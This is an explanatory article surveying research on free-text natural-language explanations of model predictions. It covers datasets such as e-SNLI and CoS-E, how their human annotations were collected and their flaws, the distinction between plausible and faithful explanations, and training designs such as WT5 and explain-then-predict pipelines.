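# Natural-language explanations learned from human examples

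## What is a free-text explanation of a model's prediction?

A free-text explanation is a short piece of ordinary prose that justifies a label, such as an account of why a photograph shows one species of bird and not another. Researchers also call it a natural language explanation or a rationale. People write these explanations for the examples in a dataset, and researchers then train or prompt models to produce similar text with their predictions. Any model that produces such text is called an explainer. Researchers hope that someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction can read a reason for it without knowing how the model works.

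A typical example comes from the *e-SNLI* dataset (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). An annotator saw the premise "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis "A white race dog runs around his yard." The annotator also saw the label, contradiction, which means that the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is. The annotator wrote this explanation: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

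The same pair can also have a highlight, an explanation that consists of marked words or passages of the input. Here a highlight might mark "track" in the premise and "yard" in the hypothesis. Those are the right words, but the reader still has to work out why they clash. The free text supplies the missing piece, a fact about where race tracks are, which neither sentence contains. (It also says "usually", which is rather weak support for a contradiction. People explain loosely.)

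### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them by form. According to the paper, a highlight, which marks words in the input, should be compact and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone indicate the label. Some researchers also want it to be comprehensive, so that no supporting evidence stays unmarked. A free-text explanation isn't limited to the input's words, so it can include outside knowledge and can explain a picture as easily as a sentence.

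Structured explanations are also written in natural language, but the writer has to follow rules about their form. In the WorldTree datasets, for example, an explanation of the answer to an elementary-school science question is a set of single-sentence facts, about six on average, linked by the words they share. The distinction between structured and free-text explanations is not sharp. The e-SNLI annotators did not have to use set patterns, but many of their sentences follow a few common ones, such as "X is another form of Y" for pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

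Highlights fail most clearly when the reason for a label is something missing from the text. One e-SNLI premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind. The hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral because the premise neither confirms nor rules out the hypothesis, and the annotator wrote: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Highlighting words in the premise can't show that it never mentions a family tie. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only free text really justifies a neutral label.

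Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, goes further and denies that highlights alone explain anything, since they present evidence without showing how it leads to the label. Tan also distinguishes sentences that hint at a mechanism, like the one about the race track, from procedures that a reader could apply as a rule. One such procedure is to conclude that two people are married if "and his wife" appears between their names. The distinction matters when pooling datasets, because a model trained on procedures learns to write quite different explanations from one trained on mechanisms.

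A free-text explanation concerns one prediction on one input. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of text. One is chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a language model writes out before it answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it as a separate form because researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers and only later began to read it as an explanation. The other is a short description of what a component inside a model responds to, such as a neuron that is active on legal clauses. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey these descriptions in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

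### Two example tasks

Much of the research uses one of two tasks. In natural language inference, the task of the race-dog example, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In a prompt printed in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), these options are worded more plainly as whether the hypothesis is definitely true, definitely false or maybe true, given the text. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in an orange vest leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The pair is labelled as entailment, even though someone can lean over a truck without touching it, because the labels record what ordinary readers would conclude.

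The sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset, which has about 570,000. Every premise was originally a photo caption, and crowdworkers who had not seen the photo wrote the hypotheses. Camburu and colleagues added the explanations.

The other task is answering multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took groups of concepts that have the same relation to a source concept, and asked crowdworkers to write questions that mention the source and fit only one concept in the group. The resulting 12,247 questions are hard to answer by word association alone. In *Explain Yourself!*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for these questions in a dataset called CoS-E. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices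 are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

The tasks differ in how much of the reason appears in the input text. In an inference pair, the two sentences contain most of it, and the explanation adds a small link. The hamburger question contains almost none of it. An annotator could mark "with friends", but would have to supply the knowledge that people enjoy meals with friends.

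### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be good in two separate ways: it can be plausible, and it can be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines both terms, and most later work cites its definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a free-text explanation means how well people think it justifies the label. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the reasoning that led the model to its prediction.

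An explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model receives the premise "A violinist performs on a brightly lit stage" and the hypothesis "The violinist is sleeping." It answers contradiction and gives the explanation "Someone who is performing cannot be asleep." The label is correct, and the explanation is a true statement that few readers would object to. But suppose the model ignored the premise and chose contradiction because hypotheses containing the word "sleeping" usually had that label in its training data. It would have given the same answer if the violinist had been lying in bed with closed eyes. The explanation is then false about the model, and a reader who believes it will wrongly expect the model to get the bed case right.

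The shortcut in this story exists in the real data. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) ranks the words most strongly associated with each SNLI label, and "sleeping" and "nobody" top the list for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier given only the hypothesis picks the correct label 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

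They also trained one model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, and checked the first 100 test examples by hand. The label model got 66 right, but only about 7 of the explanations were correct, so word shortcuts are of little help in writing a correct explanation. This doesn't rule out the violinist case, because the violinist model can read the premise when it writes its explanation and still ignore it when it picks the label.

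A faithful explanation in the same case would be something like "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." It would be a terrible justification, but it would be useful because it would give users good reason to distrust the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They say that explainers trained on human-written explanations mainly produce plausible text, with nothing to guarantee that it is faithful. Five years later, with much stronger models, Feldhus and Kopf similarly concluded that free-text explanations from large language models are more plausible than other kinds of explanation but still not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg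 thought it unreasonable to demand perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies. They asked for ways to measure how faithful an explanation is, so that people could judge whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

Two other qualities are distinct from these. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) uses "correctness" to mean that an explanation gives a right argument for the task, whatever the model did. The violinist explanation is correct in this sense. Sun adds utility, meaning that the explanation helps a user do something, such as decide when to accept the model's answer.

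### What people's explanations are for, and what they leave out

Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human explanations. The first is to add them to the training data so that a model does better at the task. Rajani and colleagues tried this in 2019 with the language model BERT. Its accuracy on the development questions of CommonsenseQA was 63.8% without explanations and 65.5% with human explanations provided only during training. The second use is to train models to write the explanations a person would have written. The third is to evaluate a model's explanations by how closely they resemble human ones.

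In the first use, the text is teaching material. It works if accuracy goes up, so it hardly matters whether it describes anything inside a model. In the other two uses, the reason a label is correct can be mistaken for the reason a model chose it. Before any model has made a prediction, an annotator sees an input and its gold label, the answer that the dataset's builders count as correct, and writes down why that label is right. An explainer then learns to write similar sentences. A user who sees one of these sentences beside a prediction naturally reads it as the reason the model chose that label, but nobody recorded such a reason at any step.

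The usual wording helps to obscure the switch from explaining a correct answer to explaining a model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe explanations as answering why an input "is assigned" a label, without saying who assigns it. Annotators for CoS-E saw the correct answer, but their instructions were to say why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate one.

Human explanations of gold labels justify only the answers counted as correct, so they differ most clearly from explanations of a model's predictions when the model is wrong. *NILE* (2020) describes a system that writes a separate explanation for each of the three inference labels, and prints the results side by side. For a premise about two women embracing and a hypothesis about sisters hugging goodbye, the gold label is neutral, and the explanation for neutral is sensible: an embrace does not show that the women are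 sisters. For contradiction, the system wrote "The women cannot be embracing if they are hugging goodbye." This is nonsense, but it has the form of an e-SNLI explanation, and a model that has learned this form can produce an argument for whichever label it receives.

Better data collection would not obviously close the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood a model well enough to write down its true reasons would not need an explanation of it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still assumes that no truly faithful examples exist to train on, and instead uses what it calls pseudo-faithful ones, built around an input word found to influence the prediction. Sun likewise notes that a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so it is unclear what existing tests of faithfulness measure.

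Human explanations may not even describe their writers' own reasoning. Tan draws on older psychology, including the finding that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and on the observation that everyday explanations skip most of the steps. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation, "The men are attending the festival," just restates the hypothesis. Tan also notes that people can write explanations for incorrect labels, which is a reason to be careful about treating human explanations as a standard.

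A free-text explanation can be read as an argument for an answer or as a report on how the model reached it. Readers can check an argument against the input and reject it if it is bad, wherever it came from, but they can't check a report this way.

### Where the format came from

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), who first trained neural networks to write free-text explanations, distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Generating Visual Explanations*. If a model classifies a photograph as a western grebe, an introspective explanation might be that "filter 2 has a high activation", while a justification might be that the bird has red eyes. They chose justifications, which they considered more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision. They trained their model on photographs of 200 bird species, with sentences describing the birds. Nobody had written these sentences as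 explanations, so they rewarded the model for sentences from which a second classifier could identify the species.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, generated explanations for a program playing the arcade game Frogger. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud as they played, built a grammar from what the players said, and trained a network to translate game states and moves into similar sentences. They wanted to explain each move "as if a human had performed the behavior", and stated that the explanations need not reflect how the program actually decided.

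In 2018, e-SNLI brought the format to text classification on a large scale. Camburu and colleagues chose free-form sentences over a formal language because end users can read them and annotators can write them without training. They also made a more ambitious claim about one of their models, which wrote an explanation first and then predicted the label from the explanation alone. They argued that when such a model predicts correctly, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons.

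## How are human explanations collected, and how good are they?

Most explanation datasets come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 65 datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed, more than 90% relied on human annotators. The others used existing text, such as the closing paragraphs of fact-checking articles. The largest of the 65 with free-text explanations is e-SNLI.

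### The e-SNLI procedure

Camburu and colleagues collected the explanations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace. Workers received each sentence pair with its gold label already assigned.

The worker began by highlighting the words that seemed essential, under rules that depended on the label:

- For entailment, at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, at least one word in each sentence.
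- For neutral, at least one word in the hypothesis and none in the premise.

A pair is neutral because the hypothesis contains a detail that the premise doesn't settle. Workers tended to look instead for details in the premise that the hypothesis leaves out, and the rule for neutral pairs is meant to prevent this mistake.

The worker then wrote an explanation that used the highlighted words. Only half of them had to keep their exact spelling, because a stricter rule might have forced people to write ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to include words that weren't highlighted, because it was meant to state a link between the key words. Camburu and colleagues wanted sentences that make sense to someone who hasn't seen the pair, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women". For entailment, the worker had to account for every part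 of the hypothesis that doesn't appear in the premise, while one good reason was enough for the other two labels.

Checks in the browser rejected any explanation that had fewer than three tokens (roughly, words) or that copied the premise or the hypothesis. Workers could still pass these checks without explaining anything by writing "Just because [the premise] doesn't mean [the hypothesis]", which fits every neutral pair. The researchers listed 56 such templates and searched the whole dataset for them. They flagged every explanation with an edit distance of less than ten from a template, meaning that fewer than ten single-character changes would turn one into the other. They had the flagged explanations, 11% of the dataset, rewritten.

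Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

### How many of the explanations are wrong?

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. They gave partial credit, so an explanation with two of three required arguments lost a third of a point. They report error rates of 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral.

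Explanations for entailment pairs scored worst, partly because entailment often takes several arguments. Suppose the premise is "Two girls in raincoats run across a field" and the hypothesis is "Children are outdoors." A full explanation has to state that girls are children and that a field is outdoors. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one argument. In many other entailment pairs, the hypothesis is little more than a shortened copy of the premise, so there is almost nothing to explain, and workers tended to repeat the sentence. The grading rules also widened the gap between entailment and the other labels, because a single good argument earned full marks for a neutral or contradictory pair.

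The overall error rate of 9.62% is hard to reconcile with the rates for the three labels. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, so the overall rate should be close to the plain average of the three, which is about 12%. It could be as low as 9.62% only if fewer than a fifth of the sampled pairs were entailments. For the whole dataset, one wrong explanation in eight is probably a better estimate than one in ten.

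### CoS-E and ECQA

For CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for CommonsenseQA answers, Rajani and colleagues used the same two steps with looser rules. A worker saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, highlighted at least one word of the question, and wrote an explanation of at least four words that did not just copy part of the question or the choices. One worker explained each question. Rajani and colleagues deleted explanations that followed templates such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct" and collected replacements.

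Some of the explanations are good. For a question about a drunk man whom people couldn't understand, where the answer is "slurred speech", the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." Others explain nothing. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted repeated phrases in version 1.11 of the dataset, which has 10,962 explanations. They found "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" given as the explanation for 529 different questions, and think a single worker was probably responsible. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and "this word is the most relevant" and its variants appear 522 times. Together, these phrases make up about 11% of the dataset.

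The explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" has exactly four words, the minimum length. "Health complications" has two, so the length check can't have worked on every submission. Wiegreffe and Marasović quote Narang and colleagues, who complained of finding the explanation "american horror comedy film directed" for a question about a little girl who didn't want anyone kissing boys.

Rajani and colleagues acknowledged that many explanations were noisy, but found them good enough to train a language model. Using them as the standard for a model's explanations would require higher quality. In version 1.0 of their dataset, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. This figure doesn't measure quality, because both a good explanation and a sentence that only repeats the answer can contain it.

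In 2021, Aggarwal and colleagues collected ECQA, a new set of explanations for CommonsenseQA. Each explanation gives reasons for the right answer and against the wrong ones. Some CoS-E workers had already ruled out wrong answers unprompted. Rajani and colleagues found this in explanations that mentioned wrong choices, and took it as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people to reason about.

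One CommonsenseQA item concerns monkeys in the wild, and its answer is Thailand. The CoS-E explanation is "thailand - Wikipedia", which looks like a pasted web page title. The ECQA explanation is that wild monkeys live in Thailand and that the other options are not wild places. An explanation written under the e-SNLI rules would probably fall in between, such as "Thailand has wild areas where monkeys live." That sentence stands on its own and links the key words, but it ignores the other options. The ECQA version is the most informative of the three, although dismissing all the other options in one sentence is also somewhat formulaic.

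Crowdwork went better for Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a dataset of about 290,000 questions about images, than for CoS-E. Workers had to pass an exam first, and they wrote the question, the answer and the explanation themselves. The lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours and sent feedback, and a small group of trusted workers rated about one submission in 50 so that the researchers could remove people who did poorly. The explanations average 16 words, and almost every one is unique. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend the dataset's guidelines as a model.

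### Are templates bad?

The e-SNLI filter removed the 56 templates on its list, but the remaining explanations still lacked variety. In a later paper, Camburu and colleagues listed 28 patterns, each tied to one label, that these explanations largely follow. They called this a natural consequence of the task.

Wiegreffe and Marasović ask what makes the 28 surviving patterns better than the 56 that the researchers threw out. One plausible answer is that most of the discarded templates contain the whole premise or hypothesis, so a simple program could fill them in. To use the surviving pattern "X is another form of Y", a writer must find the two words that matter and name the relation between them. Good explanations for some tasks may therefore have a standard structure. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to run a pilot study first to see how people explain the task without restrictions.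 If the explanations share a structure, the annotation form should include it.

Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, goes further and proposes replacing free text in this task with proofs from a logic program. The wording of e-SNLI explanations varies so much that researchers have no reliable automatic way to compare a model's explanation with a human one, and they usually check 50 to 100 by hand. To prove an entailment, the program searches for a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, the entailment holds, and the record of failed attempts is the explanation. Abzianidze thinks it realistic to get such proofs for at least 20,000 of more than a million existing inference problems. That dataset would be useful, but it would leave out up to 98% of the problems, presumably including many that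 depend on everyday knowledge, such as the fact that race tracks are not usually in people's yards.

Label-specific patterns make the label easy to predict from the explanation. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time. A model that learns to write in this style can make its label obvious without giving much of a reason for it.

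### Few writers, and one explanation where many would do

Annotation artifacts are patterns that come from how people made a dataset rather than from the task itself. One example is the link between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI. The habits of individual writers can also be artifacts. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a finding by Geva and colleagues that models pick up the characteristics of particular annotators when a dataset has only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples.

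They count e-SNLI among the datasets with too few writers because its paper reports an average of 860 explanations per worker. That average can't be right, because the paper also reports 6,325 workers, who would then have written about 5.4 million explanations, and the dataset has about 600,000. The true average must be just under 100, and 860 may be a misprint for 86. The concern still applies, though, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 403. With an average that low, at least one worker must have written well over a thousand explanations.

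Another problem is that most datasets record only one explanation for each example, even though there can be several. Explanations vary a lot even in length. Abzianidze found that the longest explanations in the e-SNLI validation data average about 18 tokens and the shortest about 9.

The explanations also vary in their reasoning. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations of inference labels into eight kinds, such as noting that the premise doesn't mention something or appealing to social norms. A trained annotator applied the scheme to 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with three explanations each. In 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations used more than one kind of reasoning for the same label, though the annotators split some long explanations into parts, which raises the figure slightly. The share was 78% for entailment but 48% for neutral, where many writers just point to the missing information.

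Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons. For one sentence pair, two annotators marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. If a dataset contains only the first explanation, a model that gives the second can lose marks for a good answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore recommend collecting several explanations per example, from a large pool of people, wherever the task allows more than one good reason.

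### Collect and edit

Wiegreffe and Marasović's main proposal for improving quality is to collect explanations in two stages, a method they call collect-and-edit. In a few earlier datasets, a second group of workers judged explanations written by a first group or generated by a program. In collect-and-edit, the second group also rewrites them. More than one person then works on each explanation, so one person's habits matter less. Drafts that needed fixing are also useful as examples of what a model should not write.

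In 2021, the evidence for editing was indirect because it came from studies that weren't collecting explanations. Bowman and colleagues had workers edit hypotheses for an inference dataset instead of writing them from scratch, and found fewer artifacts in part of the data. Parikh and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers who wrote descriptions of data tables from scratch produced rather monotonous sentences.

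e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with pictures, provides more direct evidence that skipping human review does harm. It replaced each premise with the photo the premise originally described and kept the hypothesis, label and explanation. But a photo shows things that its caption leaves out, so many labels became wrong. People redid the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but the training set still has artifacts in its entailment and neutral pairs. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect that a full round of editing would have removed most of them.

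Several of their other recommendations take little effort. Researchers should publish the exact instructions that annotators saw, and should teach annotators the labels and test them before asking for explanations. They should also say which of the instructions are only for convenience. For example, the e-SNLI rule that an explanation must make sense by itself suits that dataset, but plenty of valid explanations would break it. A more ambitious suggestion is to collect explanations of why one label is right instead of another. ECQA partly does this, because its explanations include arguments against the wrong choices. None of this helps much with tasks that people can't explain well even after training, such as detecting lies.

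### Explaining one's own label

A worker who has to explain someone else's label may not agree with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that the explanation is then "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess." They prefer to have the same person choose the label and explain it. Where that isn't possible, they suggest at least asking workers whether they agree with the label. The published procedures for e-SNLI and CoS-E include neither step.

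Later datasets for natural language inference have the same people choose and explain the labels, and they keep the resulting disagreements. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) analyses two of them. LiveNLI (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,404 explanations for 122 sentence pairs, or more than eleven per pair. VariErr (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024) has 1,933 explanations for 500 pairs.

When annotators disagree, the sentence may have two reasonable readings, or someone may have made a mistake. *EVADE* (2025) describes how VariErr uses a second round of annotation to tell these cases apart. People read each explanation and judge whether it supports the label its writer chose. If it doesn't, the label is probably an error; otherwise, it may be a legitimate minority view. VariErr contains 7,732 of these judgments, four for each explanation. The check requires free-text explanations because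 a label alone doesn't show the annotator's reasoning.

Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators rather than the sentences. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that the VariErr annotators differ in how often they choose each label, and that some pairs of annotators agree more than others. If a dataset keeps one explanation per sentence pair, its explanations therefore depend partly on who wrote them.

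For the newest dataset of this kind, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, took 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral and gave each one to five new annotators. The instructions were much simpler than those for e-SNLI. Annotators chose a label, explained the choice in one short sentence, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6, with no highlighting. The researchers recruited students and colleagues rather than crowdworkers.

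All five new annotators agreed on only 105 of the 225 pairs. The majority label was still neutral for most pairs, but it changed to entailment for 31. The e-SNLI workers who received those 31 pairs had to explain why the pairs were neutral.

The explanations show where annotators disagree. In one pair, the premise is that a dog is playing with a football, and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Two annotators chose entailment because a dog that plays is most likely happy. Three chose neutral because it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy. Neither group made a mistake. Annotators were generally confident even when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with 5.39 when all five agreed.

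These numbers probably overstate how much people disagree about SNLI in general. Riedler and colleagues chose only neutral pairs and deliberately included many whose label had changed when a photo replaced the premise. Three of the 21 annotators also co-wrote the paper, although the main findings held without their annotations.

The same annotators later judged each hypothesis against the photo. The researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person for the same hypothesis. In 157 pairs, the person kept the label but gave a different reason once the evidence changed.

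LiveNLI, VariErr and this new dataset together cover fewer than 900 sentence pairs. They are useful for studying how people explain, but far too small to replace e-SNLI as training data. One way to avoid the cost of human annotation is to have language models write the explanations. *EVADE* uses models both to generate explanations and to check them, replacing the two rounds of human work behind VariErr. It also cites a 2025 result in which models, like the e-SNLI workers, explained labels that somebody else had chosen, in this case people. Those explanations were about as useful as human ones for estimating how a group of people would divide over the labels.

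## How is a model trained to explain itself as people do?

The model receives an input, sometimes with its label, and learns to imitate the explanation an annotator wrote for it. Designs differ mainly in whether the label or the explanation comes first, and in whether one model produces both.

### The training objective

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the input and the text so far. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the tokens the annotator used become more probable. For an input x, a label y and a human explanation made of tokens e₁ to eₙ, training tries to maximise

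log P(e₁ | x, y) + log P(e₂ | e₁, x, y) + … + log P(eₙ | e₁, …, eₙ₋₁, x, y)

In the race-dog example, training raises the probability of "yard" after "A race track is not usually in someone's" and lowers the probability of other words.

Some models generate an explanation without being given the answer. Rajani and colleagues tried both approaches on commonsense questions. One of their models generated an explanation from the question, the answer choices and the words "commonsense says". The other was given the question, the choices and the answer, followed by the word "because".

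A model that explains its own predictions also has to make predictions, so its training needs a second part. Camburu and colleagues combined the two in one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

L_label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the gold label. L_explanation is the same quantity for the human explanation, summed over its words, so it is much larger than the loss for a single label. The weight α compensates for this. The researchers tried nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation data, without considering the quality of the explanations.

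Neither term measures whether the explanation describes how the model chose its label. If a model labels the violinist example using only the word "sleeping", training still favours "Someone who is performing cannot be asleep" over a sentence that mentions the shortcut, because annotators only wrote explanations of why the label was correct.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a single network need not use the same computation to predict labels and to imitate explanations. If it is large enough, it could learn to do both equally well without relying on shared information.

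In Camburu and colleagues' model, the part that writes explanations receives the gold label during training but the model's own predicted label afterwards. It is therefore trained only on correct answers, but in use it must also produce explanations for wrong predictions.

### Label first or explanation first?

Camburu and colleagues built both versions from recurrent neural networks, which were commonly used for text before today's language models. In the predict-then-explain version, an encoder turns the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each. A classifier uses the two vectors, their difference and their product to choose a label. A second network then writes the explanation from the same information, with the label as its first word.

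The explain-then-predict version has two separately trained networks. The first generates an explanation from the sentence pair, without the label, and the second predicts a label from the explanation alone. The researchers also tried adding attention to the first network, which lets it draw on individual words of the two sentences as it generates the explanation.

| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
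|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

When the model learned to give its explanation after its prediction, its accuracy barely fell, but only about a third of the explanations were correct. Giving the explanation first lowered accuracy by a little over two points but seemed to improve the explanations a good deal.

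However, the models differed in more than whether they predicted or explained first. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. Much of the best score also comes from attention, which the predict-then-explain model did not have. The researchers graded the explanations themselves, on the first 100 test pairs, and with a sample that small the scores are uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs the model labeled correctly. The other two figures seem to cover all 100, and if so, the gap is somewhat wider than it looks.

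Some failures show that much of what the models learned was the form of an explanation. In one example, the premise is that three firefighters are coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The gold label is neutral. The predict-then-explain model chose contradiction and wrote that the firefighters cannot be "putting out a fire and putting out a fire at the same time". The phrase "at the same time" is typical of explanations for contradictions, but the model named the same activity twice. The attention model chose neutral and wrote, correctly, that the firefighters may not be putting out a fire inside the station.

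### WT5 and the single string of text

Two years later, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) dropped the special architecture in *WT5?!*. They started from T5, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of web text, which handles every task by turning one piece of text into another. To get explanations, they changed only the text. The input begins with "explain", and the target output is the label, followed by "explanation:" and the human explanation.

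In this format, the race-dog input becomes "explain nli hypothesis: A white race dog runs around his yard. premise: A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", where "nli" stands for natural language inference. The target is "contradiction explanation: A race track is not usually in someone's yard." If an example has no human explanation, the input omits "explain" and the target contains only the label, so a training set can mix examples with and without explanations.

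The label and the explanation form one string, so the ordinary next-token objective covers both and no α is needed. Their order matters for faithfulness because the model writes "contradiction" before any word of the explanation, so the written explanation cannot have influenced the label.

Narang and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 100 examples from each dataset. Five raters saw each input with the predicted label and the explanation, and said whether the explanation supported the label. An explanation counted as good if most of them said yes. On e-SNLI, 90% of the explanations from the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, were good, compared with 78% of the human explanations in the dataset. On CoS-E, 30% of the model's explanations were good, compared with 16% of the human ones.

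By this measure, the model's explanations were therefore better than the human ones it had learned from. That was not difficult on CoS-E, where many of the human explanations are junk. On e-SNLI, part of the reason may be that a model trained on half a million explanations learns the typical ones and not the mistakes of individual workers. The raters judged only plausibility, meaning whether the text supported the label. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

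Starting from a pretrained model made a large difference on unfamiliar text. Camburu and colleagues tested their 2018 model on MultiNLI, an inference dataset that covers many genres of speech and writing. When the model predicted the right label, only 1.92% of its explanations were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic. WT5 was trained on labels from MultiNLI but on explanations only from e-SNLI, and raters accepted 82% of its MultiNLI explanations. The two models were trained and graded differently, but the difference in grading could hardly explain such a large gap.

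Narang and colleagues also trained the model on e-SNLI explanations and asked it to explain answers to commonsense questions. This worked for most questions once they had relabelled them to look like inference problems. In an example the researchers picked as one of the better ones, the model was asked where one can obtain a bass fiddle. It answered "music store" and explained, "A bass fiddle is an instrument." The explanation is true and has the form of an e-SNLI explanation, but it leaves out the fact that music stores sell instruments.

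### One model or two?

WT5 is a self-rationalizing model, meaning it outputs both the label and the explanation. The main alternative is a pipeline, like Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict design, in which one model writes the explanation and a second model predicts the label from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the two designs, using the 220-million-parameter version of T5 for every model. The pipeline needs two copies, so it had twice as many parameters. The figures below are label accuracies.

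| Dataset | Label only | Self-rationalizing | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The pipeline did worse on all three datasets, and by ten points or more on both versions of CoS-E. To find out why, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a label predictor on human explanations and tested it on explanations from different sources. The pipeline's explanations were less useful for predicting the right answer. On the three-choice questions, the predictor's accuracy was 84.84% with human explanations, 62.00% with the self-rationalizing model's and 53.47% with the pipeline's.

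The likely cause is that the pipeline's writer never trains on labels. To write a useful explanation it must settle on an answer first, and it has to pick up that skill indirectly, from the explanations. With more than half a million e-SNLI examples and three fixed labels, it can. With fewer than 10,000 commonsense questions, each with its own choices, it mostly can't. (Many CoS-E explanations also make little sense without the question, which the pipeline's label predictor never sees.)

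Pipelines appeal to researchers because the label predictor's only input is the explanation, so the explanation determines the label. But this guarantee covers only the second step. If the writer has already classified the example as a contradiction, perhaps because of the word "sleeping", it can produce a sentence in the usual style for contradictions, and the label predictor can infer the label from that style. The success of Camburu and colleagues' explanation-only classifier shows how easily that could happen. The pipeline would then not explain how the writer chose the label, which is what a user wants to know.

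### Does learning from explanations improve accuracy?

In the table above, training the T5 model on explanations as well as labels lowered its accuracy by 0.14 points on e-SNLI, 4.32 on three-choice CoS-E and 6.14 on five-choice CoS-E. This seems surprising, because an explanation contains more information than a label.

The best-known positive result is CAGE, which Rajani and colleagues built in 2019. They trained OpenAI's first GPT model to write CoS-E explanations from the question and the choices. They then gave these explanations to BERT, which picked the answer and, unlike a pipeline's label predictor, also saw the question. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development questions from 63.8% for BERT alone to 72.6%, compared with a gain of 1.7 points from using human explanations only in training. On the test questions, CAGE scored 64.7%, up from the previous best of 54.8%, but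 that earlier score came from GPT without BERT, so the comparison on the development questions is fairer.

The gain disappeared on a harder version of the dataset, which had five answer choices instead of three. On this version, CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Using human explanations only in training still helped a little, at 58.2%. In some of the errors, GPT's explanation contained the right answer but BERT did not use it. For a question about where to keep spare linens near your socks, GPT generated "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but BERT selected a different answer. With explanations, accuracy also fell on two other commonsense datasets, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

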